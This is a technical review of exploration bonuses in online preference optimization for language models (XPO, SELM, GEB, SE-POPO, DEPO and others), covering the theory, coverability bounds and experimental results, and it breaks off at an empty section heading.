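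The bonus has to be weak, though. Suppose the rare response were worse by 1/2. Each comparison would raise the DPO loss of the policy that favors it by about 0.09 on average, relative to the reference model. The bonus lowers that policy's loss by 18.75α per round, so if α were above about 0.005, XPO would keep giving the bad response.

### Why lowering a probability is optimistic

For one prompt, the identity behind DPO links the best policy for a reward r to the attainable value J*(r):

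β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − J*(r).

If a response from the reference model has a fixed reward, lowering its log-probability under the policy by 1 raises the attainable value by β. So a policy that makes the reference model's responses improbable corresponds to a reward under which much better responses exist. XPO selects such a policy unless it fits the preference labels too poorly.

Xie and colleagues show that the identity also holds when the model chooses one token at a time. Let f(s, a) estimate the value of adding token a to the text s, and let v(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(f(s, a)/β). Any policy that gives some probability to every token the reference model can produce has the form

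π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp((f(s, a) − v(s))/β).

Taking logarithms and summing over a response's tokens gives the sum of f(s, a) − v(s). If each f(s, a) equals the token's reward plus the value v of the resulting text, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's total reward minus the value at the prompt. If the estimates are wrong, their errors remain in the sum, and fitting the labels reduces those errors.

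The proof of the guarantee rests on an exact formula for a policy's shortfall. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward r, let J be the KL-regularized objective under r, and define e(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y). Then

J(π*) − J(π) = β E_ref[log π(y) − log π*(y)] + E_π[e(y)] − E_ref[e(y)].

Substituting the identity for π* and canceling terms confirms this. The first term is positive only if π makes the reference model's responses more probable, on average, than the best policy does, and the bonus discourages this. The other two terms measure the error in the implied reward difference between a response from π and one from the reference model, which is the kind of pair XPO collects labels on.

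Online VPO draws both responses from the current policy, which can undermine its optimism. Li and Yan give an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference model. One has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. The calibration policy mostly gives the best response. If the first pair doesn't include the best response, the method becomes optimistic about the other two, because neither has been compared with the best one. The policy then produces only those two, and comparing them with each other gives no information about the best one. With probability at least 16%, the method stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for up to ½ exp(R/β) rounds, where R is the range of possible rewards. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds.

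### Coverability

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover all the candidate policies:

C_cov = min over μ of the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y), over all responses y and all candidate policies π.

The reference model doesn't have to be a good μ, and nobody has to find a good one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes this as best-case coverage.

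*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the coverability C_cov equals the sum of m(y) over all responses y, where m(y) is the highest probability that any candidate policy gives to y. If every ratio π(y)/μ(y) is at most C, then m(y) ≤ C μ(y), and summing over responses gives Σ m(y) ≤ C. Choosing μ proportional to m makes the two sides equal.

In the two-response example, one policy almost always gives the common response and the other almost always gives the rare one, so C_cov is about 1 + 1 = 2. The best policy's largest probability ratio to the reference model is 518.

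The theorem assumes that every candidate policy keeps |β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| below some V on every response. With a suitable α, after T rounds and with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that XPO returns satisfies, up to constant factors,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V + R) e^(2R) √(C_cov L/T), where L = log(|Π|T/δ) × log² T

and |Π| is the number of candidate policies.

No exp(1/β) appears because the policies can put only limited probability on new responses, where a response y counts as new until the earlier policies' probabilities for it add up to m(y). Over all rounds, the policies can put a total probability of at most 2m(y) on y while it is new, and so at most 2C_cov on all new responses. Once a response is no longer new, the data contain it often enough for a serious error in its implied reward to show up as a poor fit.

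This argument compares the current policy only with earlier policies. Comparing it with the reference model could give a probability ratio as large as exp(V/β). The second response in each pair always comes from the same distribution, so its probability cancels. VPO's proof lacks this cancellation, so its bound contains an exponential in 1/β.

Halving β squares the number of rounds in which online DPO can fail, ignoring the constant factor of ½. Halving it doesn't change XPO's bound if V stays the same. A developer using XPO can therefore shrink β as T grows, so that the guarantee covers true reward as well as the KL-regularized objective.

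Nobody knows how large C_cov is for language models. Without further structure, the only general upper bound on it is the number of possible responses, which is extremely large. Xie and colleagues also prove a version of their result for rewards and values that are linear in d features, where about d replaces C_cov.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Several of the theorem's assumptions are mild for language models. The proof requires deterministic transitions, which hold for single responses because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. They fail when a user's reply or a tool's output arrives partway through. The bound V is harder to judge because log-probability ratios add up over tokens and can be large for long responses. The theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a policy class that contains the best policy.

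The need for deliberate exploration may not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies preferences without a hidden reward and finds that training without explicit exploration can again depend exponentially on the KL parameter. Its method avoids this by searching for opponents that expose poorly covered responses.

The most demanding assumption is that XPO minimizes its loss exactly. The bonus involves a single response, so log Z doesn't cancel as it does in DPO. This makes the loss non-convex even for policies built from linear features, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as β approaches zero, which is where exploration is supposed to help most.

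Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that nobody knows how to minimize XPO's loss in polynomial time, even with few possible responses. They also prove a lower bound on the number of responses that any method must generate if it learns about responses by sampling them. Suppose one response is good and the reference model gives it once in C times. Unless the learner labels a sizable fraction of all responses, the number it must generate is at least about the smallest of C, a number exponential in 1/β, and a number exponential in the number of features. It can sample from the reference model until the good response appears, or search blindly for policy parameters that make that response likely.

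Exploration can reduce the number of labels needed without reducing computation. In the two-response example, XPO only had to choose between two listed policies, one of which already favored the rare response, but a real optimizer has no such list. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many responses from the reference model and, in its first phase, requests feedback only on those whose features differ enough from earlier ones. The rarity of the good response affects how many responses it generates, but not how much feedback it needs. Generating more responses to save labels is worthwhile if the labels come from people, but less so if they come from a reward model that takes little compute to run.

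### The test on Llama 3

The published XPO paper is purely theoretical, but an earlier version, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), includes an experiment. Xie, Foster and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using a preference model as the labeler. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same setup but no exploration bonus.

| | Before training | Iterative DPO | XPO |
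|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.46 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks judged by a language model, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. XPO leads by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the leads could be due to chance. XPO's lead on GSM8K is larger, but iterative DPO was slightly ahead on each of four further reasoning benchmarks. Over all nine academic benchmarks, XPO averaged 59.6 and DPO averaged 59.5.

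XPO also came close to a model trained on four times as many generated responses, scoring higher on Arena-Hard and lower on the other two benchmarks in the table. But iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, also beat that model on Arena-Hard, so the comparison isn't good evidence that the bonus helps.

The experiment also departed from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, a sampling scheme that Xie and colleagues warn can fail. The bonus lowered the probability of those responses rather than of responses from the reference model. Its weight was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. For comparison, at β = 0.1, the DPO loss on a pair with equal implicit rewards has a gradient of magnitude 0.05 with respect to each response's log-probability.

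With only three policy updates, the theory guarantees very little, because Xie and colleagues' theorem for large batches includes a term of order V C_cov/T, where T is now the number of updates. The experiment shows that developers can add the bonus to an ordinary training pipeline without visible harm, but it can't show that the bonus made the model explore or that exploration caused the higher scores.

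*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises a related concern about earlier exploration bonuses. These often come from averages over the current policy's responses, but the learner relies mainly on old comparisons with limited coverage. The paper's method computes the bonus from those comparisons and favors directions in the model's representation space that they cover poorly.

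### When one response nearly always wins

XPO's bound still contains e^(2R), so the number of comparisons needed grows like e^(4R), as it did for χPO. Xie and colleagues, too, describe this exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an online learner can avoid it by choosing better pairs to compare.

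Lopsided comparisons again give little information. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 8, and a poor one has 0. Against the poor response, the first loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000, so it would take thousands of labels to tell them apart this way. If the two good responses are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels would be enough.

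XPO always draws one response from the reference model, so it may keep making the uninformative comparison. Li and Yan prove this for an example with the same three rewards, where the reference model gives each of the two good responses with probability 1/κ and the poor one otherwise. As long as the good responses win every comparison, both get the same high fitted reward, and the policy splits its probability evenly between them. With probability at least 1/64, the method stays measurably below the optimum for up to κ or ½e^R rounds, whichever is smaller. For R = 10 and κ = 20,000, that is about 11,000 rounds. At a small β, the even split lowers average reward by about 1. The exponential in XPO's bound therefore reflects, at least in part, how the method behaves.

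Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, changes the bonus to reward a high predicted win rate against the policy that supplies the second response, instead of a high predicted reward. It also periodically replaces that policy with the one it has just learned.

The second change replaces the opponent in stages. If the best response beats the opponent almost every time, the learner needs only enough labels to find a policy that beats it, for example, 90% of the time. That policy's reward is about 2.2 higher than the opponent's. It becomes the next opponent, and after about R intervals the opponent is close to the best response. At that point, a small shortfall in win rate means a small shortfall in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, it falls short of the best reward by at most 20R times the response's shortfall in win rate.

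The number of samples then grows like R⁷ instead of e^(4R):

| R | R⁷ | e^(4R) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 2,981 |
| 5 | 78,125 | 485 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

These growth rates omit constants, so they don't predict how many labels either method would need. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d features. Describing them this way may take many more features than describing the reward, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general models. β must also shrink faster than 1/√T.

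Computing the full bonus requires fresh samples from the policy during every update, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They dropped the part that needs these samples and proved that this changes little when β is small. The remaining term lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO's bonus does.

They then compared all three methods after three iterations on another fine-tuned Llama 3 model of the same size:

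| | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same labeler as in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

XPO again led iterative DPO by about 2 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the first result is somewhat less likely to be pure luck. But Chen and colleagues argue that developers should care most about scores from the labeler used in training, and by that measure SE-POPO leads DPO by only one point. Both exploratory methods also produced slightly longer responses, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

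A separate test supports their argument about opponents more directly. They trained iterative DPO either with both responses from the current policy or with one from the reference model. After three iterations, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. The average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third iterations in the first version, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 in the second. (The paper's table swaps the two final rewards, judging by its text and main results.)

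Li and Yan solve this problem by comparing each policy with the one before it and measuring the optimism against the latest policy. Their bound on total regret has no exponential factors and grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small. A reference model that rarely gives good responses increases the bound by a factor of only κ^β, which is about 2 for κ = 1,000 and β = 0.1. But the analysis covers a single prompt, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible responses, so the result isn't yet useful for language models.

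## Do the exploration bonuses make models explore?

Exploration bonuses seem to lead models toward responses that the reference model rarely gives, but there is little evidence that these are the responses whose reward is most uncertain. In theory, a bare version of the usual bonus has no effect, but the bonus does have an effect in the published losses. In experiments, the bonuses tend to raise scores by a point or two, but few of those experiments measured exploration directly.

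### Self-exploring language models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, propose the simplest bonus of the family. Their method, SELM, prefers reward functions under which some policy would do much better than the reference model:

minimize over r: fitting loss − α × max over π of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

Subtracting E_ref[r] removes the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined. The DPO identity then gives a loss on the policy:

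DPO loss + αβ × E_ref[log π(y|x)].

XPO uses the same bonus, which is also VPO's when the calibration policy is the reference model.

Zhang and colleagues split a dataset of 61,000 preference pairs into three parts, one for each iteration. The current model writes one response to each prompt, a small ranking model compares it with the two responses in the dataset, and training uses the best and the worst of the three. The trained model then becomes the reference model for the next iteration. The baseline, iterative DPO, follows the same steps without the bonus. After three iterations the scores were:

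| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, SELM | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 22.2% | 24.3% | 7.46 | 7.61 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | 34.7% | 8.18 | 8.25 |

After two iterations, SELM was slightly behind DPO on AlpacaEval with both models. The Llama run also used α = 0.0001, a value at which the Zephyr model behaved much like plain DPO, so it's doubtful that the bonus caused the Llama model's gain.

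Zhang and colleagues show that a larger α shifts the model's responses toward higher rewards. They present this as evidence of exploration, but a model that merely learned faster would show the same shift.

The bonus may also be unable to start exploration under gradient descent. The average of log π over the reference model's responses is highest when π equals π_ref, so its gradient there is zero, and each SELM iteration begins at that point. In the student example, lowering the probability of a sampled blunt reply makes the polite one more likely. But one sample in ten is polite, and lowering its probability has nine times the effect in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel on average.

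After the labels move the policy, the bonus pushes it further in whichever direction they moved it. An exact optimizer that compares complete policies, as XPO did in the two-response example, wouldn't have this problem.

### A proof that the bonus cancels

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses fails to produce optimism. They define optimism by a condition on derivatives. If B is the bonus and π_s is the mixture of policies that has generated the data so far, they require

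∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂B/∂π(y|x) ] < 0.

The inner derivative is the push that the bonus gives to a response's probability. The condition requires this push to be weaker for responses that earlier policies gave more often. In their analysis, Li and colleagues use the reference model in place of π_s.

Their first lemma takes B to be the attainable value J*(r). It states that adding this bonus leaves the set of learned policies unchanged. The proof has two steps. The attainable value for a prompt is β log Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r/β)]. The proof then replaces r with β log(π/π_ref), which gives

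Z(x) = E_ref[π/π_ref] = 1.

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bonus disappears and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

The replacement drops the calibration constraint. The full DPO identity is r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Omitting β log Z(x) doesn't affect the DPO loss, because the term cancels between the two responses, but here that term is the bonus. Rewards that differ only by a constant lead to the same policy, and the proof always uses the one whose attainable value is zero.

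In the student example with β = 1, if the polite reply is better by 2, the calibrated rewards are 1.8 and −0.2, and the attainable value is 0.29. The lemma's replacement lowers both rewards by 0.29, which brings the attainable value to zero. It also brings the attainable value of every other reward function to zero, so the bonus can no longer favor one over another.

The lemma is therefore right about a bonus with no fixed zero, but none of the three published losses has that form:

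- **VPO.** In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, the calibration policy fixes the zero, so the bonus varies with the learned policy.
- **SELM.** The paper opens with a bonus on the highest reward alone, which has no fixed zero. The later subtraction of E_ref[r] supplies one, so the objection applies only to the opening motivation.
- **XPO.** Xie and colleagues derive the bonus from the reference model's responses, not from the formula in the lemma, and their theorem covers the resulting loss directly.

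Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the practical losses work, and they attribute this to adaptations and approximations. They even show that the SELM and XPO losses fit their own definition of optimism.

They also object that VPO's experiment replaced the calibration policy with rejected responses, whose average reward isn't zero. This is easy to fix, since subtracting a constant from the reward can make it average zero over any set of responses. The real problem is that VPO's theorem assumes a calibration policy fixed in advance, while the rejected responses depend on what the learner has already tried.

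### Other divergences

With other penalties the bonus doesn't cancel, and Li and colleagues prove that it draws the policy back to the reference model. Their second lemma covers α-divergences, a family that includes the usual KL divergence, the Hellinger distance and forward KL, in which the two arguments are swapped. If f defines the divergence and z = π/π_ref, they replace r with β f′(z), and the attainable value becomes

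β E_ref[z f′(z) − f(z)].

For forward KL, this is β E_ref[log z], which is highest when the policy equals the reference model. Maximizing it has the same effect as the supervised term in *pessimistic* VPO.

This result also depends on dropping a constant. If the reward must instead average zero over the reference model's responses, the attainable value can't be negative under any of these divergences, for the same reason as under KL. SELM's subtraction would therefore work with them too, though Li and colleagues say it can't be extended beyond KL.

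The table shows each bonus, divided by β, for a policy that gives the student the polite reply 45% of the time. Every bonus is zero for the reference model, so a negative value pulls the policy back toward that model.

| Penalty | No fixed zero | Calibrated to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 | 0.29 |
| Hellinger | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Forward KL | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared | 0.68 | 0.68 |

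The chi-squared row contradicts a further theorem by Li and colleagues, which extends the pull toward the reference model to any divergence where x f″(x) is monotone. They list chi-squared as an example. Their proof shows that the reference model is the only stationary point with positive probabilities, but not that this point is a maximum. For chi-squared, the reference model is a minimum, so the bonus pushes the policy away from it.

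Li and colleagues also trained models with the uncalibrated bonus, which has no fixed zero. With the Hellinger penalty, the win rate against the starting model fell from 72.7% to 71.5% for a Mistral model and from 71.1% to 68.2% for a Llama model. With forward KL, it fell from 51.1% to 47.5% for Mistral but rose slightly for Llama. Omitting the calibration can evidently lower the win rate, but the published methods include it.

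### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' own proposal, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), replaces z in the formula with a function u that the developer chooses:

B = β E_ref[u f′(u) − f(u)].

If u depends only on π(y|x), it must decrease as π increases and stay above α, the parameter that selects the divergence. For the usual KL penalty, α is 1 and the bonus is β E_ref[u] plus a constant. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the SELM and XPO bonus.

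Another choice is u = 2 − π, which makes the bonus a constant minus β E_ref[π]. If the policy gives the polite reply with probability p, then E_ref[π] = 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p, so the bonus grows by 0.08β for every ten percentage points of probability that the policy moves to the polite reply. Unlike the logarithmic bonus, it favors the rarer reply from the first step. It also meets the optimism condition, because its derivative with respect to π(y) is −β π_ref(y), which is −0.9β for the blunt reply and −0.1β for the polite one.

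But a bonus can meet the condition and still discourage exploration. Li and colleagues also propose u = 1/π, which in this example gives a bonus of β(0.9/(1 − p) + 0.1/p). From p = 0.1, the quickest way to increase this bonus is to make the polite reply even rarer.

| Bonus to maximize, divided by β | Slope in p at 10% | Favors the polite reply when p is |
|---|---|---|
| −E_ref[π] | +0.8 | anything |
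| −E_ref[log π] | 0 | above 10% |
| E_ref[1/π] | −8.9 | above 25% |

All three satisfy the condition, which concerns how the push changes with π_ref while π stays fixed. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, and 1/π changes so steeply for rare responses that this more than offsets their small weight in the average.

A third choice, u = arctanh(1 − π) + 1, adds little, because for a rare response it is close to −½ log π plus a constant, which is the SELM bonus with half the coefficient.

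The experiments differ from these formulas in two ways. First, the code presumably rescales the probability of a response, because a response of several hundred tokens has a probability so small that −π would have almost no gradient. The paper doesn't explain how. Second, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses. They argue that this preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of whatever it is applied to, so if that is where rejected responses lie, it would suppress rare responses. In practice, the restricted bonus pushes down the probability of rejected responses, which DPO already does. With u = 2 − π, the restriction raised the Mistral model's win rate from 79.8% to 81.0%.

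### Did the models explore?

Li and colleagues trained both models for three iterations on the same prompts, with a reward model as the labeler. Under the KL penalty, the win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts were:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
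| GEB, u = 2 − π | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| GEB, u = 1/π | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| GEB, u = arctanh(1 − π) + 1 | 79.7% | 75.0% |

None of the three earlier bonuses beat DPO on more than one model. XPO and VPO led on Mistral but trailed on Llama. GEB was ahead of DPO throughout. Its average lead over five repeated runs was between 1.0 and 3.1 points, with standard deviations of about 1 point, so some of the gain is probably real. However, Li and colleagues tried several bonus weights and kept the best result, which favors GEB over DPO, which has no such weight. They didn't repeat the runs for the earlier bonuses.

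In the last iteration, models trained with GEB produced more responses that had low probability under the reference model than the model trained with DPO did. This is the most direct evidence that a bonus changes which responses a language model samples. The responses were hardly more varied, though. Distinct two-word sequences made up 27.0% of all two-word sequences for DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% for GEB. GPT-4 rated the responses from both methods as about equally coherent, so the GEB models weren't reaching low probabilities by writing nonsense.

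The result is clearer in a bandit with 1,000 arms, where the best arm had a very low initial probability and the learner collected 32 comparisons in each of 5,000 rounds. DPO settled on an inferior arm, while all three versions of GEB found the best one. One of those versions uses u = 1/π, so the wrong initial direction in the two-reply example need not determine the outcome when training uses samples.

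The largest gains came on mathematics problems chosen to be hard for the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that the model solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

| Test | DPO | GEB, range over three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
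| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

Theory predicts that exploration should help most here, because the right answers are rare under the reference model. But a model can also improve its success rate within 16 attempts by keeping its answers spread out at test time, whether or not it discovered anything during training. A bonus that lowers the probability of sampled answers could produce that spread by itself. The comparison also leaves out SELM, XPO and VPO, so it doesn't show that GEB's particular form matters.

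### Novelty is not uncertainty

A response is novel if the reference model rarely gives it. Its reward is uncertain if the reward functions that still fit the labels assign it different values. Either can occur without the other. After a thousand comparisons between the polite and blunt replies, the learner can estimate the reward gap accurately, but the polite reply is as rare under the original reference model as before. Similarly, the reward of a paraphrase of a well-studied reply may be nearly certain even if no model has ever produced that text. Conversely, the labeler may never have compared two replies that the reference model gives often, so the reward gap between them may be uncertain.

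The bonuses above measure novelty. In theory, the complete loss still responds to uncertainty, because preference labels increasingly outweigh the bonus as they accumulate. This requires the optimizer to find the best trade-off between the two, and a few updates with a tiny bonus weight may not find it.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to estimate the uncertainty itself. Its method, DEPO, describes each response by averaging a frozen language model's internal activations over the response's tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. For each pair of responses, ψ is the difference between the two descriptions. Past comparisons go into a matrix

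V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

and the uncertainty of a new pair is the radius

b = c √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where c sets the scale. The radius is large when few past pairs differed in the same direction. With a single direction, ψ = 1 and λ = 1, it equals c/√(1 + n) after n comparisons, so 99 comparisons reduce it to a tenth of its initial value. A bonus based only on the reference model's probabilities would not have changed.

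The estimate depends on the features because the theory assumes that the reward is linear in them. If a wrong date affects labelers' preferences but barely changes the averaged activations, the radius can be small while the reward is still unknown.

In DEPO's full bonus, the policy gains by giving more probability to responses with a large radius. Computing it requires fresh samples during every update, so the practical method uses stored pairs instead. For each pair it adds a term to maximize,

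α σ( β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + b ),

where y′ is the response from the policy that supplies the opponent. As printed, this term raises the probability of y′, whereas the corresponding term in SE-POPO, the method it builds on, lowers it. That may be a misprint. The larger problem is that b is a constant for a stored pair, whatever the policy does. It can't direct the policy toward uncertain responses. It only changes how strongly the term acts on that pair, and with the default setting, which makes the median b about 0.02, the change is at most about 2% for a typical pair.

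DEPO's theoretical advantage is doubtful too. The paper replaces a regret bound of order d√T with one of order √(dT/v), where d is the number of features and v is the smallest average squared variation of ψ in any direction. Since ψ has length at most 1, v can't exceed 1/d, so the new bound is never smaller than the old one.

After three iterations on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, DEPO nevertheless had the best scores:

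| | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same labeler as in training | 72.5% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 |

The three baselines' scores are within 0.1 of those Chen and colleagues reported for SE-POPO and its rivals. Fresh training runs would usually differ by more, so these scores probably aren't independent evidence for the older bonuses. In a programming test where the labels came from running the code, DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems compared with 57.6% for DPO, 18.8% of medium ones compared with 14.5%, and 9.7% of hard ones compared with 8.7%.

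The paper also measures how widely the collected comparisons spread over the feature space. The ten most common directions account for 69% of the variation under DPO, 62% under XPO and SE-POPO, and 59% under DEPO. These figures would be modest evidence that all three bonuses broaden exploration, but they are inconsistent with the effective dimensions the paper reports, which are 73% of the maximum for DPO and 81% for DEPO. By the paper's own definitions, if ten directions account for 69% of the variation under DPO, its effective dimension is at most 21 out of 512, or about 4%.

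## Is deliberate exploration needed at all?

Deliberate exploration is unnecessary if the reference model already gives good responses fairly often, or if β is large compared with the range of rewards. Theorems published since 2024 show that a KL-regularized learner can then succeed without an exploration bonus, and with fewer labels than ordinary bandit theory requires. These theorems are consistent with the lower bound for online DPO because the bonus-free methods either assume good coverage or have guarantees that weaken exponentially as β shrinks.

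### What fresh responses add without a bonus

Sampling from the current policy is useful even if it discovers nothing, because it lets the developer apply the KL penalty to the responses the model actually gives. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares offline DPO with classical RLHF on this point. The paper calls classical RLHF online because it samples from the policy, although it collects no new labels.

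Pipano and colleagues found that DPO's loss doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the data. This matters even when the implicit reward is nearly exact. Suppose the reference model produces only two of three possible responses, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both. At β = 0.1, each then has exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 10% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

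Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs a reference model that covers every possible policy. For classical RLHF, the reference model only has to cover policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β, because the trained policy stays within that distance if the learned reward is between −R and R. Even that can be demanding, since a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response exponentially more probable.

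Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates that penalty from unlabeled responses that the current policy generates. For the results in the table, GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summary win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL from reference model | 44.9 | 27.1 |
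| Pythia 2.8B, summary win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL from reference model | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization gains are at least about twice the standard deviation across three seeds. The Llama model scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before training, so on that test HyPO only avoided the drop that DPO caused. HyPO also has an extra penalty weight to tune. Still, it used no new labels, so its advantage can't come from learning more about what labelers prefer.

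New labels also correct the learned reward on responses that the policy now favors. The theorems below concern how many such labels a learner needs.

### Why a small reward error costs so little

Under a KL penalty, the loss from a wrong reward grows with the square of the error. Let r be the true reward and Δ the error in the learned reward r̂ = r + Δ. The exact solution from the first section implies that the learned policy falls short of the optimum by β KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r).

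To calculate this divergence, move gradually from the true reward to the learned one. For t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the best policy for the reward r + tΔ, and let

A(t) = log E_ref[exp((r + tΔ)/β)].

The first derivative of A is the average of Δ under π_t, divided by β. The second derivative is the variance of Δ under π_t, divided by β². The KL divergence equals A′(1) − A(1) + A(0), which is the integral of t A″(t) from 0 to 1. Multiplying by β gives

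shortfall = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t Var_t(Δ) dt ≤ (1/(2β)) × (largest variance of Δ under any π_t).

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a similar bound, in which Δ² is averaged under one of these intermediate policies. The bounds involve Δ² because the KL penalty is strongly convex in the policy, which gives the objective a rounded peak. Near the peak, moving half as far from it lowers the objective by a quarter as much.

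In the student example at β = 1, the true reward gap is 1. If the learner estimates it as 1.2, its policy gives the polite reply 27% of the time instead of 23%, and the shortfall is 0.0038. An estimate of 1.1 reduces the shortfall to 0.0009. Without a penalty, the learner would always give the reply with the higher estimated reward. It would then lose the whole reward gap if an error were just large enough to reverse the ranking, so the loss can be as large as the error.

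The average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. A KL-regularized learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to get within ε of the optimum, rather than the usual 1/ε².

This advantage appears only at high precision. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for β below 1/4 and small ε, some problems require at least about

log N × min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

labels, where N measures the size of the reward class. The first term is smaller only when ε is below β. At β = 0.01, a developer who would accept a shortfall of 0.05 gains nothing from the fast rate.

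### Two rounds of sampling

The bound involves errors under the intermediate policies, but the learner only has labels on responses it has sampled. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by sampling in two stages:

1. Draw m pairs of responses from the reference model, label them, fit a reward, and compute the best policy for that reward.
2. Draw n pairs from this new policy, label them, refit the reward to all m + n pairs, and return the best policy for the result.

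The first stage has to make the learned reward accurate to within about β on every response. An error of that size can change a response's probability only by a constant factor, because the exact solution depends on exp(r/β). The policy used in the second stage therefore gives every response a probability within a factor of e⁴, or about 55, of what the intermediate policies give it, so the labels collected on its samples cover the responses that matter for the final policy.

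How many pairs the first stage needs depends on a coverage coefficient D². It compares the largest squared difference between two candidate rewards on any single response with the average squared difference on the reference model's responses, after removing a constant for each prompt. Leaving out log N and a factor exponential in the reward range, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, the two stages need about

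m ≈ D²/β² and n ≈ 1/(βε).

Coverage affects only the number of pairs needed in the first stage. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage needs about 10,000 pairs. If coverage multiplied the number needed in the second stage, as it does in many earlier bounds, the total would be about a million. Zhao and colleagues also prove a result for a different coefficient, the largest probability ratio among policies near the reference model, and that coefficient still multiplies the number of pairs needed.

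The method is convenient for human labeling because the model changes only once between batches. In a simulation with five responses, splitting the samples equally between the two stages gave a much smaller shortfall than drawing them all from the reference policy. Because that reference policy chose uniformly among the five responses, the simulation is evidence that a second stage helps, but it doesn't test whether the method can find rare responses.

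### Removing the coverage condition

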